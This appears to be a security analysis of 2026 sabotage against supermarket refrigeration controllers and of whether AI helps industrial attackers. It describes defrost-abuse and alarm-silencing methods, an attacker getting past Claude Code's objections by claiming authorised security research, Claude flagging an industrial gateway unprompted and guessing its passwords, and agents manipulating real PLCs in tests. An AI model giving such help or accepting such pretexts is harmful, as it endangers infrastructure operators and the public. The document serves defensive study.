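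### The second wave, 1 and 2 November

On the night of 1 November, attackers struck shops in Belgium, Luxembourg, Sweden, Ireland, the Netherlands, Estonia and Portugal. DomainTools' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) adds Italy, Finland, Germany and Romania from later reports, as well as attempts against British meat processors. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported at least nine affected countries, and Khaleej Times' *Iran rejects France's 'baseless, one-sided accusations' on fridge cyberattack* (2026) later gave at least 11. This wave reached more countries than the French one but hit far fewer establishments. The Straits Times gives a total of more than 100.

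Some of those establishments may have lost little. The Irish chain SuperValu took chilled and frozen food off the shelves in 13 shops as a precaution. A butcher in Athens found that somebody had set a refrigeration unit to 150 °C, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*. A technician needed two hours to regain control, and the meat was unharmed.

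Whether the attackers could reach a shop seems to have depended on how its equipment was connected. A spokesperson for the Swedish chain ICA said its few affected shops had connections outside the chain's central network, according to Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*. Stephan Moelans, who runs the Belgian refrigeration company Sabcobel, said most of his customers had moved to a secure connection after the French attack. Those precautions may help explain why the second wave was smaller, although the attackers may also have wanted fewer targets.

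### How a freezer can heat its contents

The cooling coil in a freezer is colder than the air around it, so moisture from the air freezes onto it. The frost blocks the airflow and insulates the coil, so the freezer uses more electricity to do less cooling. To clear the frost, the controller stops the cooling up to several times a day and warms the coil, usually with an electric heater or hot refrigerant. Cooling starts again when the ice has melted and the water has drained. A normal defrost is short enough that the food stays frozen.

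The attackers changed the defrost settings so that the heating stayed on. At an Intermarché in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, a defrost lasted eight hours and raised the temperature to about 50 °C, according to DomainTools.

A cabinet's 3-kilowatt heater gives off 1.5 kilowatt-hours of heat in a half-hour defrost, and much of that melts the frost. If the defrost is prolonged to eight hours, the heater gives off 24 kilowatt-hours. Thawing a kilogram of typical frozen food from −20 °C takes about 0.08 kilowatt-hours, so this is enough to thaw nearly 300 kilograms. In practice some of the heat escapes into the shop, and the air in the cabinet becomes hot long before the food does.

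Raising the setpoint alone would have done less damage. A freezer set to 50 °C stops cooling, and its contents slowly approach the temperature of the shop. A full household freezer with the door shut can keep food frozen for about two days without power. Supermarket cabinets warm faster, but many would still have held frozen food by opening time. The defrost heater allowed the attackers to spoil food in one night, and it could make a cabinet hotter than the room. Some chilled cabinets have no such heater and defrost by pausing the cooling, so they could not have reached 50 °C this way.

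Several reports confuse the temperature the attackers set with the temperature the equipment reached. A heater can warm a cabinet only until heat escapes through the walls and doors as fast as the heater supplies it. If a cabinet loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the shop, a 3-kilowatt heater can keep it at most 30 degrees warmer, or 50 °C in a 20 °C shop, even if the attackers set a higher temperature. The Korea Times says that French units reached 50 °C for about six hours. Clubic's *Des hackers de la honte ont réglé des chambres de l'Établissement français* says that the attackers set the temperature to 50 °C. Both may be right, but a sensor beside the heater would also show a much higher temperature than that of the food a shelf away.

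### Alarms and independent protection

When a supermarket is closed overnight, an alarm is usually the only way for staff to learn that a freezer is warming up. A central controller collects the temperatures from the shop's cabinets and sends a message to the manager or a maintenance company if one is too high. Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* (2026) reports that the attackers in France disabled these alerts, so a fault that a technician might have corrected within an hour or two could last until the first employees arrived.

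At least some alarms worked in the second wave. ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C* reports that managers of Delhaize shops in Belgium received text messages at about 4 a.m. and puts the attack at around 2 a.m. Moelans says it started at about midnight. Even with a two-hour delay, the same 3-kilowatt heater would supply enough heat to thaw about 75 kilograms of food.

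Attackers could have hidden the heating instead of silencing the alarms. Martin notes that researchers at the security company Claroty had shown that a compromised Danfoss controller could stop cooling while showing staff normal temperatures. Nobody has reported this happening in either wave.

The published accounts don't explain why no protective device stopped the heating. The controller normally ends a defrost by turning off the heater when a sensor shows that the coil is warm enough, or after a time limit. If both limits are ordinary settings in that controller, an intruder who can change the settings can remove this protection, which may explain what happened. A thermal switch wired into the heater's own circuit would protect a freezer as a cut-out protects a boiler. Some French cabinets may have had such a switch, but evidently many did not, or had one that allowed temperatures high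 enough to spoil food, as a switch meant only to prevent fires would.

Refrigeration plants have relief valves, but these don't respond when food warms up. As with the heating in Lviv, the attackers caused a kind of harm that the machinery's protections were not designed to prevent.

Moelans told the Belga news agency that a thorough repair requires new software and physical changes to the refrigeration units, but he did not say what the physical changes were. Patrick Lamplmair of the security company Tributech told ITPro that equipment should check every setpoint against physical limits before applying it. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026) reports that on 5 November five American agencies gave operators similar advice, to set reasonable limits on the devices downstream of the main controller. Such limits help only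 if an intruder at the main controller can't change them.

#### The French blood service

An attack on three storage sites of the French blood service (EFS) shows how much a separate alarm can change the outcome. The sites, in the Bourgogne-Franche-Comté region of eastern France, hold donor samples and frozen plasma for transfusions and medicines. On the night of 1 November, attackers used the systems of a supplier, Coolworld, to change the temperature and defrost settings of cold rooms there. They set rooms that should have stayed at −30 °C to 110 °C.

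Clubic and Entrevue's *L'Établissement français du sang face à une intrusion* (2026) show that 110 °C was only the commanded temperature for the rooms, although Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) describes them as having been turned to a boiling temperature. An on-call technician saw the temperatures rising during the night. Staff regained control of some units, switched others off and moved their contents. The service lost no blood products.

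The attackers had ordered a far higher temperature at the blood service than the 50 °C reported from the French shops. The service avoided losses because it had sensors the attackers had not reached and someone awake to respond. Its deputy director, Sophie Le Cam, credited monitoring systems independent of the supplier, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Des chambres froides de l'Établissement français du sang victimes d'une cyberattaque*.

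The date and the altered defrost settings make a connection between the blood service and supermarket attacks likely, but it is unproven. *Des pirates informatiques prennent le contrôle de congélateurs de plasma sanguin* (2026) says there is no evidence either way on whether Coolworld used the makes of controller that the attackers had exploited in supermarkets.

### How the attackers got in

French investigators found compromised controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss and the American company Copeland, including Copeland's Dixell range. Shops connect such controllers to the internet so that technicians can fix faults remotely and head offices can monitor energy use.

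Officials and companies disagree about which weakness the attackers used. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, pointed to flaws in the controllers' management pages that an intruder could exploit from outside. Danfoss said most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received updates, and Copeland identified a flaw in discontinued controllers. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters the French refrigerators had been online with default passwords. DomainTools also blames default installations.

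These accounts may describe different shops, because an attacker who needs a software flaw to enter one controller can use the factory password on the next. In one speech, Britain's cyber minister said the attack exploited known flaws and cited weak passwords as an example of poor security. The American advisory likewise lists login bypasses, the insertion of hostile code and weak configurations.

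The difference matters to owners because a flaw needs a software update, while a bad password needs to be changed. It matters less for judging the attackers' knowledge. Exploiting a flaw takes more computing skill than entering a default password, but neither requires any understanding of refrigeration. Once inside, the attackers could use the controllers' own functions. DomainTools calls the method "trivial", which is fair for the commands but perhaps understates the work of finding and changing equipment at 700 sites in one night.

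Many owners could have reduced the risk beforehand. Cooling Post reports that Danfoss had fixed a set of flaws in one of its controllers in August 2025 and advised customers not to expose management pages to the internet. Nobody has established whether the attackers used those flaws. Owners of discontinued models could not install a fix, but they could still disconnect the controllers from the internet. Many eventually did, and on 5 November the internet-scanning company Censys reported that the number of exposed controllers in the affected product lines had fallen by 53 per cent.

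### The arithmetic of attacking 700 sites

The loss at each shop was modest compared with the damage specialists usually associate with industrial sabotage. The manager of an ICA shop in Sjöbo, Sweden, estimated the value of its destroyed goods at several hundred thousand kronor. At roughly 11 kronor to the euro, a loss of 300,000 kronor is about 27,000 euros. Across 700 sites, that would total about 19 million euros, or about 32 million if each shop lost 500,000 kronor. These figures are rough, because a butcher has less to lose than a large supermarket and a fire can cost far more than the food, but they are consistent with the reported losses of tens of millions.

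As the number of sites grew, the attackers' work increased much more slowly than their victims' losses. Suppose four people spent three months learning how one family of controllers worked and writing a program to change its settings. That is about 2,000 hours, or less than three hours for each of 700 sites. If each site had required one person to study it for two weeks, the same team would have needed almost seven years. The staffing figures are invented, but the comparison holds for any attack in which most of the work goes into learning the product.

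This is the trade-off that Langner described in 2013, in which attackers accept less reliability at each site so that they can hit many. The attackers in France did not need every freezer to overheat, because the attack would still have been national news if a third of the freezers had not responded to the command.

Uniform equipment makes such an attack possible. In 2025 a Copeland vice president said that about two-thirds of grocery stores in North America used the company's products (Jacobs, *Copeland refrigeration controllers hit by critical flaws threatening supermarkets and cold storage*). The share of vulnerable stores may have been smaller, because he was speaking of the whole product range and a controller behind a well-configured firewall is hard to reach. Shortly before the second wave, the research company Forescout counted 12,976 exposed refrigeration services in 99 countries.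 One controller can offer several services, so the number of exposed shops may have been lower.

The American agencies issued their warning partly because the same products are common in the United States. Their advisory, quoted at length in Food Processing's *Feds Warn U.S. Grocers About Refrigeration Cyberattacks in Europe*, says attackers can force units into continuous heating and defrosting. It lists the risks as lost stock, fire, shorter equipment life and harm to people who eat unsafely stored food. It adds that staff may be unable to see the current temperature.

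The agencies did not say whether attackers had already hit refrigeration in the United States. Freezers had failed in August at shops on at least six American military bases, and MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems* cites a Reuters report that the Defense Department was treating the failures as suspected hacking. Army criminal investigators have opened an inquiry, according to CBS News' *Federal agencies warn organizations about potential cyberattacks on industrial refrigerators*. The Pentagon has not confirmed a cyberattack, so it is too early to call these failures a trial run for the European waves.

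### The French attribution to Shahid Kaveh

On 9 November, CERT-FR, the incident response team within ANSSI, published a five-page report that blames Iran for the October attack and names Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Revolutionary Guard's Cyber Electronic Command. The Cyber Crisis Coordination Centre, which brings together ANSSI, the military cyber command and the intelligence services, carried out the investigation.

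According to the report, the unit operates under several online names, including CyberAv3ngers, Soldiers of Solomon, Mr. Soul and Cyber Isnaad Front. If this is correct, one organisation defaced the American water controllers in 2023, destroyed the compressors in Israel and heated the French freezers. American agencies had already identified Shahid Kaveh as another name for CyberAv3ngers, according to *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026).

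The published evidence is of uneven strength:

- Investigators found traces of Farsi in the computers behind the attack, and the Paris prosecutor added that some internet addresses led to devices in Iran. Both are consistent with Iranian attackers, but a careful impostor could leave a few words of Farsi.
- The attackers searched for exposed equipment with FOFA, a Chinese search engine for connected devices. The report says that the unit habitually uses it, but so can anyone else.
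- CyberbanNews, an outlet that France associates with the unit, publicised the attack on 13 October. By then the attack was already in the news.
- The computers used against the freezers had also scanned industrial equipment made by Schneider Electric. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports that the unit had conducted mass reconnaissance of such equipment in April, including in France.

France's conclusion is probably right. The best evidence is the overlap in computers, because an impostor would have had to use the unit's own infrastructure or imitate it closely. Outsiders can't fully check that overlap, since the report doesn't publish everything that links those computers to Shahid Kaveh. Reuters could not establish how the French had reached their conclusion, but three people told the agency that Microsoft had privately connected Iran with the October attack at least two weeks before the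 announcement.

Iran's foreign ministry rejected the accusation as baseless on 10 November and mocked "a government that cannot even manage the temperature of its own refrigerators". A Revolutionary Guard spokesman later warned France of an Israeli "false flag" trap and said that the Guard does not target civilians, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran's Revolutionary Guard warns France of Israeli 'false flag' trap*. As reported, neither statement addressed the technical evidence in detail.

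The French report doesn't cover the second wave. After the French announcement, UA.News' *France links supermarket freezer attack to Iran*, relaying Ars Technica, still described those attacks as unattributed. The pro-Russian groups NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest had released a video on 4 November claiming responsibility for the supermarket attacks. DomainTools points out that the video's details were already public, and both groups have a history of exaggeration. Romania's national cybersecurity director did not suspect a state, because the method was so simple. That reasoning is weak, since a state can also use a simple method if it works. But the method had been public for three weeks by then, so a copycat could have repeated it.

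### The hydropower sites

While attacking the shops, the attackers also targeted Schneider Electric controllers at several small French hydropower plants. The report describes the effects as moderate. Révolution Énergétique's *Des petites centrales hydroélectriques françaises victimes de cyberattaques attribuées à l'Iran* notes that the report does not say how many plants the attackers reached, which ones, or what happened to the water or the turbines.

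If the attackers had similar access in both cases, one possible explanation for the contrast with the freezers is that general-purpose controllers are harder to misuse. A refrigeration controller has labelled menus, whereas a PLC at a hydropower plant may open a gate, run a pump or do nothing important, depending on the program an engineer wrote for that site. An intruder can learn from the PLC's model how to change an output, but not what the output controls.

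La Nouvelle Tribune reports that the unit has had scripts that can control Siemens and Rockwell equipment since June 2024. Such scripts contain product knowledge, so an operator can use them without having that knowledge. They would help less at a hydropower plant than a defrost command helps in a supermarket, because the operator would still have to learn what each controller does.

The plants may also have been better protected. Turbines commonly have independent protection against overspeed, and a small plant can often close its gates and stop without lasting harm, whereas food spoils if nobody restores refrigeration soon enough. Or the attackers may have treated the plants as secondary targets and made little effort there.

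Crude attacks can disrupt small power plants. ANSSI reports in Global Security Mag's *Recommandations à destination des acteurs du secteur de l'énergie et de l'eau* that hacktivists stopped a French wind farm for several hours through an exposed management page, and that the owner lost money. Without knowing what "moderate" covers, we cannot say whether the hydropower plants suffered more than disruption, or treat the contrast with the shops as a proper test of the bottleneck claim.

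### How much the attackers had to know about refrigeration

The October attack is the clearest evidence so far that attackers can make a company lose goods without understanding the process they attack. They needed to know that food spoils when it gets warm, but they did not have to invent a way of heating it, because the controllers already had one. Hundreds of shops in competing chains threw food away on the same morning, so the evidence of the loss doesn't depend on a hacktivist's video or a single security company's report.

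The extreme values in the second wave also suggest that the attackers were not thinking like refrigeration engineers, who would not expect a cold room to reach 110 °C or a butcher's refrigerator to reach 150 °C. The attackers may have entered the highest numbers the software accepted. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because someone who understood defrosting might choose an unreachable limit so that the heating never ended.

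Defenders of the bottleneck claim can reply that somebody did understand the process. The attackers chose the one ordinary function that adds heat, struck when the shops were closed and silenced the alarms. If France is right about Shahid Kaveh, the unit had also practised. HeadTopics, in a Persian summary of the French report, says that the unit claimed a sabotage campaign in March and April 2026 that affected Israeli refrigeration equipment, and that it had used the techniques since at least April. This is better evidence of knowledge than the spoiled food, because we don't have to infer the attackers' understanding from their success.

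But the knowledge in that reply is shallow, and the attackers needed to acquire it only once. Most of the process comprehension was already built into the product. The manufacturers' engineers had worked out how to warm a coil, which sensor to watch and when to stop, and had put the result behind a labelled setting that an intruder could use without having their expertise. Krotofil and colleagues' argument that ten engineers would design ten different plants doesn't apply to a product designed once and sold to thousands of shops.

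It therefore seems that product knowledge was enough because the equipment was uniform and poorly protected. Even so, the claim that attackers must understand a process to cause damage fails as a general rule. The evidence supports only a narrower rule, that attackers without this understanding will struggle to cause damage where independent protection works. The blood service fits this rule, since a separate monitoring system saved the plasma. But the rule depends as much on the defences as on the attackers, so it is little reassurance to an industry that lacks such protection.

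The fires come closer to testing the destruction version of the claim, which concerns wrecking machinery on purpose. The attackers started at least 15 fires with a method they apparently did not adapt to each site. But the fires count against the claim only if the attackers meant to start them. Nothing published shows that they did, and a method that causes a fire at one site in fifty is an unreliable way to start fires deliberately. The fires look more like a side effect that the attackers did not foresee or did not mind.

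If the same unit attacked the Israeli plant, it had already seen compressors fail after valves were forced open. Yet the accounts of the French attack describe spoiled food and fires, not wrecked compressors. The attackers may have thought ruined food was enough, or they may have been unable to reach the right valves through the shop controllers. They may also have found that destroying compressors would require different changes in different shops, whereas almost every freezer has a defrost function.

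## What AI has supplied to attackers so far

On 3 November 2026, just after the second wave of supermarket attacks, two specialists told reporters they saw no sign of AI in them. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace said there was "no evidence AI was used, and the techniques did not require it", according to The Korea Times. Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said "this wasn't an AI attack" and noted that the flaws had long been known. The age of the flaws does not by itself rule out AI, since an attacker can also use AI to write a program that exploits an old flaw. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the same centre, wrote that an attack on American water supplies, apparently the one in July, had "nothing whatsoever to do with AI".

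The attackers who caused the widest effects therefore seem not to have used AI. But if attackers lack knowledge of machinery, they might get it from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. The best-documented case of attackers using these models near industrial equipment is an intrusion at a Mexican water utility.

### The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility

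Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government bodies and stole data. Outsiders know so much about how the attacker used AI because the company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's material in late February. Gambit asked Dragos to help with one victim, the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by a language model.

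The attackers used Claude to plan the intrusion, write the tools and revise them when they failed, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and produce reports in Spanish. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*, summarising Gambit's findings, says the attackers sent more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code, a version of Claude for programming. Claude objected to some requests, such as one to delete records of the intrusion. According to SC Media, the attackers got around this by claiming their work was authorised security research.

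Claude's largest piece of work was a program of about 17,000 lines, with 49 modules for mapping networks, collecting passwords and moving from one computer to another. The techniques were already public, and the functions Dragos lists are for office networks, not for controlling pumps or chlorine. Dragos thinks the models reduced days or weeks of programming to hours.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server running vNode, a gateway that passes data between industrial equipment and office systems and has a web page for monitoring and controlling that equipment. According to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the attacker had not prompted Claude to look for anything industrial. But Claude identified the gateway's purpose and rated it a valuable target because it probably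 led to the utility's operational equipment.

The gateway's login page required only a password. Claude researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of default passwords and guesses based on information about the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked. Help Net Security attributes this to the utility's "decent password hygiene", which is plausible, but Dragos reports only that the attempts failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had entered the OT network, so there is no sign that the intrusion reached any process equipment.

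The accounts differ on how much Claude did without instruction. Dragos writes that Claude "independently" identified the gateway and analysed how to get in. Help Net Security says that the attacker was looking for data to steal, learned from Claude that the network had an industrial interface, and then instructed Claude to attack it. Both accounts can be true if Claude found the target unprompted and attacked it on instruction. Either way, Claude gave the attacker an industrial target that he had not been looking for.

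Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have dismissed the reported breach, SC Media reports. The number of victims is also uncertain. Gambit counts nine government agencies, according to Cybersecurity Dive, while Dragos counts 11 government organisations plus the utility. These disputes are more about the size of the campaign than about what happened at the utility, for which Dragos had the attacker's scripts.

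Help Net Security argues that a model that can spot an industrial gateway and explain its importance supplies "exactly the ingredient that has been rationing this class of attack". This contradicts the article's own definition of that ingredient as the engineering knowledge of what will break a machine. Claude supplied product knowledge, namely what a commercial gateway does and where to look up its default passwords. The passwords failed, so the case doesn't show whether the gateway would have let Claude control the pumps behind it, or what Claude would have done with them.

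### The kinds of help attackers have received

A model could help an attacker in at least four ways, and only two of them appear in the public record of real attacks.

| Help from a model | Documented in a real attack? |
|---|---|
| Finding industrial equipment | Yes, inside the network at Monterrey |
| Explaining or operating a product | Yes, at Monterrey and against Siemens controllers in the United States |
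| Explaining a physical process | No |
| Planning how to damage it | No |

The Siemens case comes from *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory that the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA published on 19 August. Unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts to read and write values on American PLCs, and had disguised the scripts as monitoring tools. The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. They don't say how they identified the scripts as AI-generated, or how much longer the attackers would have needed without AI.

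The attackers found the controllers with ordinary internet-scanning services, so they did not need an AI model for that step. They also built on free software that already communicates with Siemens PLCs, so much of the protocol knowledge was available to any programmer. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies believe the attackers were reading values to learn about the sites and prepare for later sabotage. If so, the attackers were collecting plant knowledge, but the advisory doesn't say that they used a model to interpret it.

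Two earlier cases provide little evidence that AI has helped attackers cause physical damage. The wiper in Poland, which a language model may have written, erased only office computers. The suspicion that AI helped the attackers at the Israeli food plant is based only on their speed.

The two negative entries in the table are weaker evidence than they look. An attacker who asks a chatbot how a compressor fails leaves no trace of the conversation at the victim's plant. Investigators there see the commands sent to a controller, which look the same whether the sender learned about compressors from a model, a manual or a former job. Gambit could describe the role of AI in Mexico only because it had the attacker's files. For most of the attacks since 2023, nobody but the attackers has had such files.

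### Britain's simulated industrial network

Tests show what models can do more directly than incidents do, although under artificial conditions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, has built two simulated networks, or cyber ranges, to measure whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. The Last Ones imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to attack. Cooling Tower, where the attack ends in an industrial control system, takes seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both, the model starts with access to the network, there are no defenders, and nothing happens if the model sets off an alert.

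In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that a new Anthropic model had finished the corporate attack in three of ten attempts but had never finished Cooling Tower. AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the office-computing part of the range, so the test barely measured its skill with industrial systems.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the corporate attack in six. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls this the first time any model had completed both ranges. Because there were only ten attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI doesn't say which steps stopped the other seven attempts.

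The two AISI posts also don't describe what the model had to do to the simulated plant. If the last step only requires reaching a controller and sending it a command, the model could complete the range without understanding the physical process. The May result therefore shows that a model can get from an undefended office network into an industrial one and finish a prepared attack there, but it doesn't show that the model understands how cooling towers work.

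A test by Anthropic and the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is even less informative about process comprehension. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how the laboratory's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 reproduce attacks on a model of a water treatment plant in the summer of 2025, so that defenders could practise against them. The researchers gave Claude ready-made tools and estimated that it reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks. Anthropic gives no success rate. Its one example of Claude's resourcefulness is that Claude found another way past a Windows security feature when the tool for doing so failed. That is an office-computing skill, and the exercise was about reproducing attacks rather than working out how to harm the plant.

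In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for evaluating AI models in power systems and other OT. It might eventually fill this gap.

### Agents on real controllers

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from August 2026, is the most detailed test so far. It connected four real PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulated processes. A computer sent each controller the readings of a simulated tank or heater, received the controller's commands and calculated how the process would respond. Five language models tried to push the processes into a harmful state. They worked as agents, meaning they could write and run programs, look at the results and decide what to do next.

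The researchers gave each agent the controller's network address, a description of the process, a goal and live readings. They withheld the protocol, the controller's program and the list of which stored value controlled which pump or heater. Each agent had 100 actions and one hour to reach the harmful state and hold it for 30 seconds. Before the test, they checked that every process stayed stable if nobody interfered, and they confirmed that the goal was achievable by running a script with full knowledge of the set-up.

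The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs, or 31 per cent. GPT 5.5 achieved about half of these successes, succeeding in 38 of its 48 runs. The other four models each succeeded in between 5 and 15 of 48 runs. Some of the failures may have been refusals rather than inability, because the researchers counted refusals as failures.

The largest obstacle was the make of controller. Agents failed to read any value from the controller in 98 runs, 96 of which involved the Beckhoff or the Mitsubishi. They always found the Beckhoff's service but usually could not set up a working connection to it, and they usually failed to find the Mitsubishi's service. They read data from the Siemens and Schneider controllers in 118 of 120 runs. Once an agent could read from a controller, it almost always managed to change something relevant to the process.

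Another 62 runs failed after the agent had altered a relevant value, because it couldn't produce the required state and hold it. These runs provide the most evidence about how well the agent understood the process. The success rate depended heavily on the process.

| Simulated process | State the agent had to hold | Successes among runs that altered a relevant value |
|---|---|---|
| One tank | Level above 85% | 25 of 34 |
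| Heater | Temperature above 130 °C, although the controller forces cooling above 135 °C | 20 of 36 |
| Heated mixing tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60 °C | 19 of 34 |
| Four connected tanks | One tank above 85%, another between 45% and 60% | 11 of 33 |

Overfilling one tank, as happened at Muleshoe, requires very little understanding. With four connected tanks, filling one disturbs the others, and the agents succeeded only a third of the time. In runs where a model had altered a relevant value, GPT 5.5, the strongest model, succeeded in 38 of 40, and the other four together succeeded in 37 of 97. The behaviour of the process was therefore hardly an obstacle for GPT 5.5, and most of its failures came from not getting a usable connection.

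The results show that the agents could control a process, but they may have done so partly by trial and error. They had instructions to change one value or a small group at a time and then check how the process responded. When the researchers repeated 90 of the runs with extra readings from inside the process, successes rose from 38 to 57. A real intruder may get similar readings from an operator screen. But in a real plant each failed experiment might bring an engineer to the controller, while in the simulation nobody noticed them.

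The harmful states the agents had to cause were also mild. The single tank had to stay above 85 per cent, while the controller's protection acted only at 90 per cent, so an agent could succeed without making the tank overflow. By this report's definitions, that is disruption at most. The protections seem to have been part of the controllers' programs, so the agents never had to overcome a separate float switch or relief valve. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study equipment damage or the response of human operators.

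The researchers also did the planning, by choosing which state counted as harmful and telling the agents to reach it. An attacker with no engineering knowledge might not know which state to ask for. A model could probably suggest one, but none of these tests measured whether its suggestion would damage a real machine.

### Do models supply what attackers lack?

Kaspersky ICS CERT calls the Monterrey incident the first documented attempt by AI to reach OT, and describes it as "tentative and unsuccessful". But it expects models to soon supply the expertise that today's clumsy attackers lack compared with the specialists behind operations like Stuxnet. It reasons that industrial companies increasingly use models, including large public ones, for their own OT work, so the models accumulate knowledge of the field that attackers will one day exploit.

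That mechanism is doubtful because a model doesn't learn from a customer's questions unless its maker trains it on them, and business contracts often forbid this. A more likely source is the engineering textbooks, product manuals and forum posts already in models' training data. These explain why liquid destroys a compressor, but not how a particular plant has wired its valves.

Dragos is more cautious. It says that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities", and that it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. It bases this on its own investigations, mainly the Monterrey case, where the tools relied on public techniques and the attack on the gateway amounted to guessing passwords. But Dragos also describes AI as the fastest shift yet in threats to OT. The description appears in its announcement of a webinar in which Robert Lee, who heads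 the company and co-authored the industrial kill chain, sets out to separate real changes from hype.

Kaspersky is making a forecast and Dragos is describing the attacks it has seen so far, so the two companies disagree less than it seems. Dragos also says attackers need less skill and less knowledge of OT as models get better at interpreting industrial protocols and software. Jay Deen, one of its analysts, told Cybersecurity Dive that the model at Monterrey "rapidly interpreted an unfamiliar environment". Both companies sell industrial security products, and either view gives customers a reason to buy them.

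Dragos's test of novelty also leaves out the help a model can give by explaining well-known facts to an attacker who hasn't learned them. If the bottleneck is that few attackers know basic engineering, such explanations could ease it, even if they contain nothing new to a specialist. Those who defend the bottleneck claim can't easily dismiss this help as trivial, since they hold that most attackers lack this knowledge.

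A model's explanation might save an attacker only a few evenings of reading if the target is ordinary refrigeration or a water tank. The important facts about a secret or unusual plant are not in any public text, but a model could still help by interpreting stolen documents or controller programs, including programs whose parts have no names. The intruders who copied programs from American controllers in the spring of 2026 might have wanted such help, but nobody has reported that they used a model.

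The controller tests offer some support for Kaspersky's forecast. Zhou and colleagues' agents had neither the program nor the list of values, but worked out enough of both by experiment to succeed in nearly a third of the runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an attacker no longer needs all the knowledge of the target in advance, because a capable agent can recover some of it during the attack. That conclusion is reasonable for one controller and one tank, but in a plant with many connected loops, an agent that experiments on the wrong one may cause a shutdown before it learns anything useful.

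The evidence that AI helps is strongest for product knowledge. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a known attack on a WAGO PLC to another device in a test environment. But they said significant hurdles remained before anybody could repeat this without human guidance, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### What a test of a model should measure

In the supermarket attacks, a model that could not answer questions about refrigeration could still have helped to write a program that changed the same defrost settings at hundreds of shops, because the manufacturers had already built the process knowledge into the controllers. Asking a model how to make a compressor or a turbine fail would not reveal that it could help in this way. Someone who believes that attackers are limited mainly by their understanding of the process might therefore treat a model that answers badly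 as harmless.

A success rate of 31 per cent would discourage an attacker who wants to wreck one particular plant, but across 1,000 exposed sites, each as easy as the controllers in the test, it would mean about 310 successes. A useful test would therefore measure how many sites an agent can affect per hour of human work, as well as whether it can master a single difficult process.

Testing simple attacks creates the opposite risk, of blaming models for what people already do without them. The intruders at Muleshoe changed pump settings in January 2024, and there is no indication that they needed a model. The tests described here don't directly measure how much a model adds. To measure that, researchers could give two groups of people without industrial experience the same exposed controller, manuals and ordinary software, give only one group a model, and compare how far each group gets.

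The tests would also have to include the protections that limit harm at real sites. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges, which should show whether agents can avoid detection. An industrial test also needs physical safeguards, such as a float switch that the controller cannot override. If agents regularly overfilled a tank without the switch but never with it, the owner of a waterworks would learn more from that result than from a score for process comprehension.

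## What the incident record can and cannot prove

Without experiments that compare people who have engineering knowledge with people who don't, both sides of the dispute over the bottleneck claim have to argue from incidents. Critics of the claim can build a simple argument on the attacks since 2023:

1. Attackers who understood little about the physical process have caused physical effects.
2. If understanding the process were the bottleneck, they could not have done so.
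3. Therefore, understanding the process is not the bottleneck.

### Which version the argument refutes

Critics can argue from the methods used in the attacks without proving what the attackers understood. Attackers have caused physical effects with methods that require little understanding of the process, so causing those effects doesn't require much.

The argument also works only if both premises are about the same kind of effect. If attackers make a tank overflow without understanding waterworks, that disproves the claim that doing so requires that knowledge, but it has no bearing on a claim about wrecking turbines. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on which effects the bottleneck claim covers.

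| Version of the claim | Effect of a method that needs little process comprehension | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any physical effect requires process comprehension | A tank overflowed in Texas, and American utilities lost pressure | Refuted |
| Damage requires it | Hundreds of French shops lost food | Refuted as a general rule, but not for sites with working independent protection |
| Deliberate destruction of machinery requires it | Possibly the three broken compressors in Israel | Undecided |

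"Bottleneck" can also mean something weaker than a strict requirement. A lack of knowledge could defeat most attackers while a few succeed by luck or at badly protected sites. One ignorant attacker's success does not refute this claim about most attackers. Testing it would require knowing how many people had tried to damage a plant, what they knew, and how many of them succeeded.

### The reply that the claim concerns only destruction

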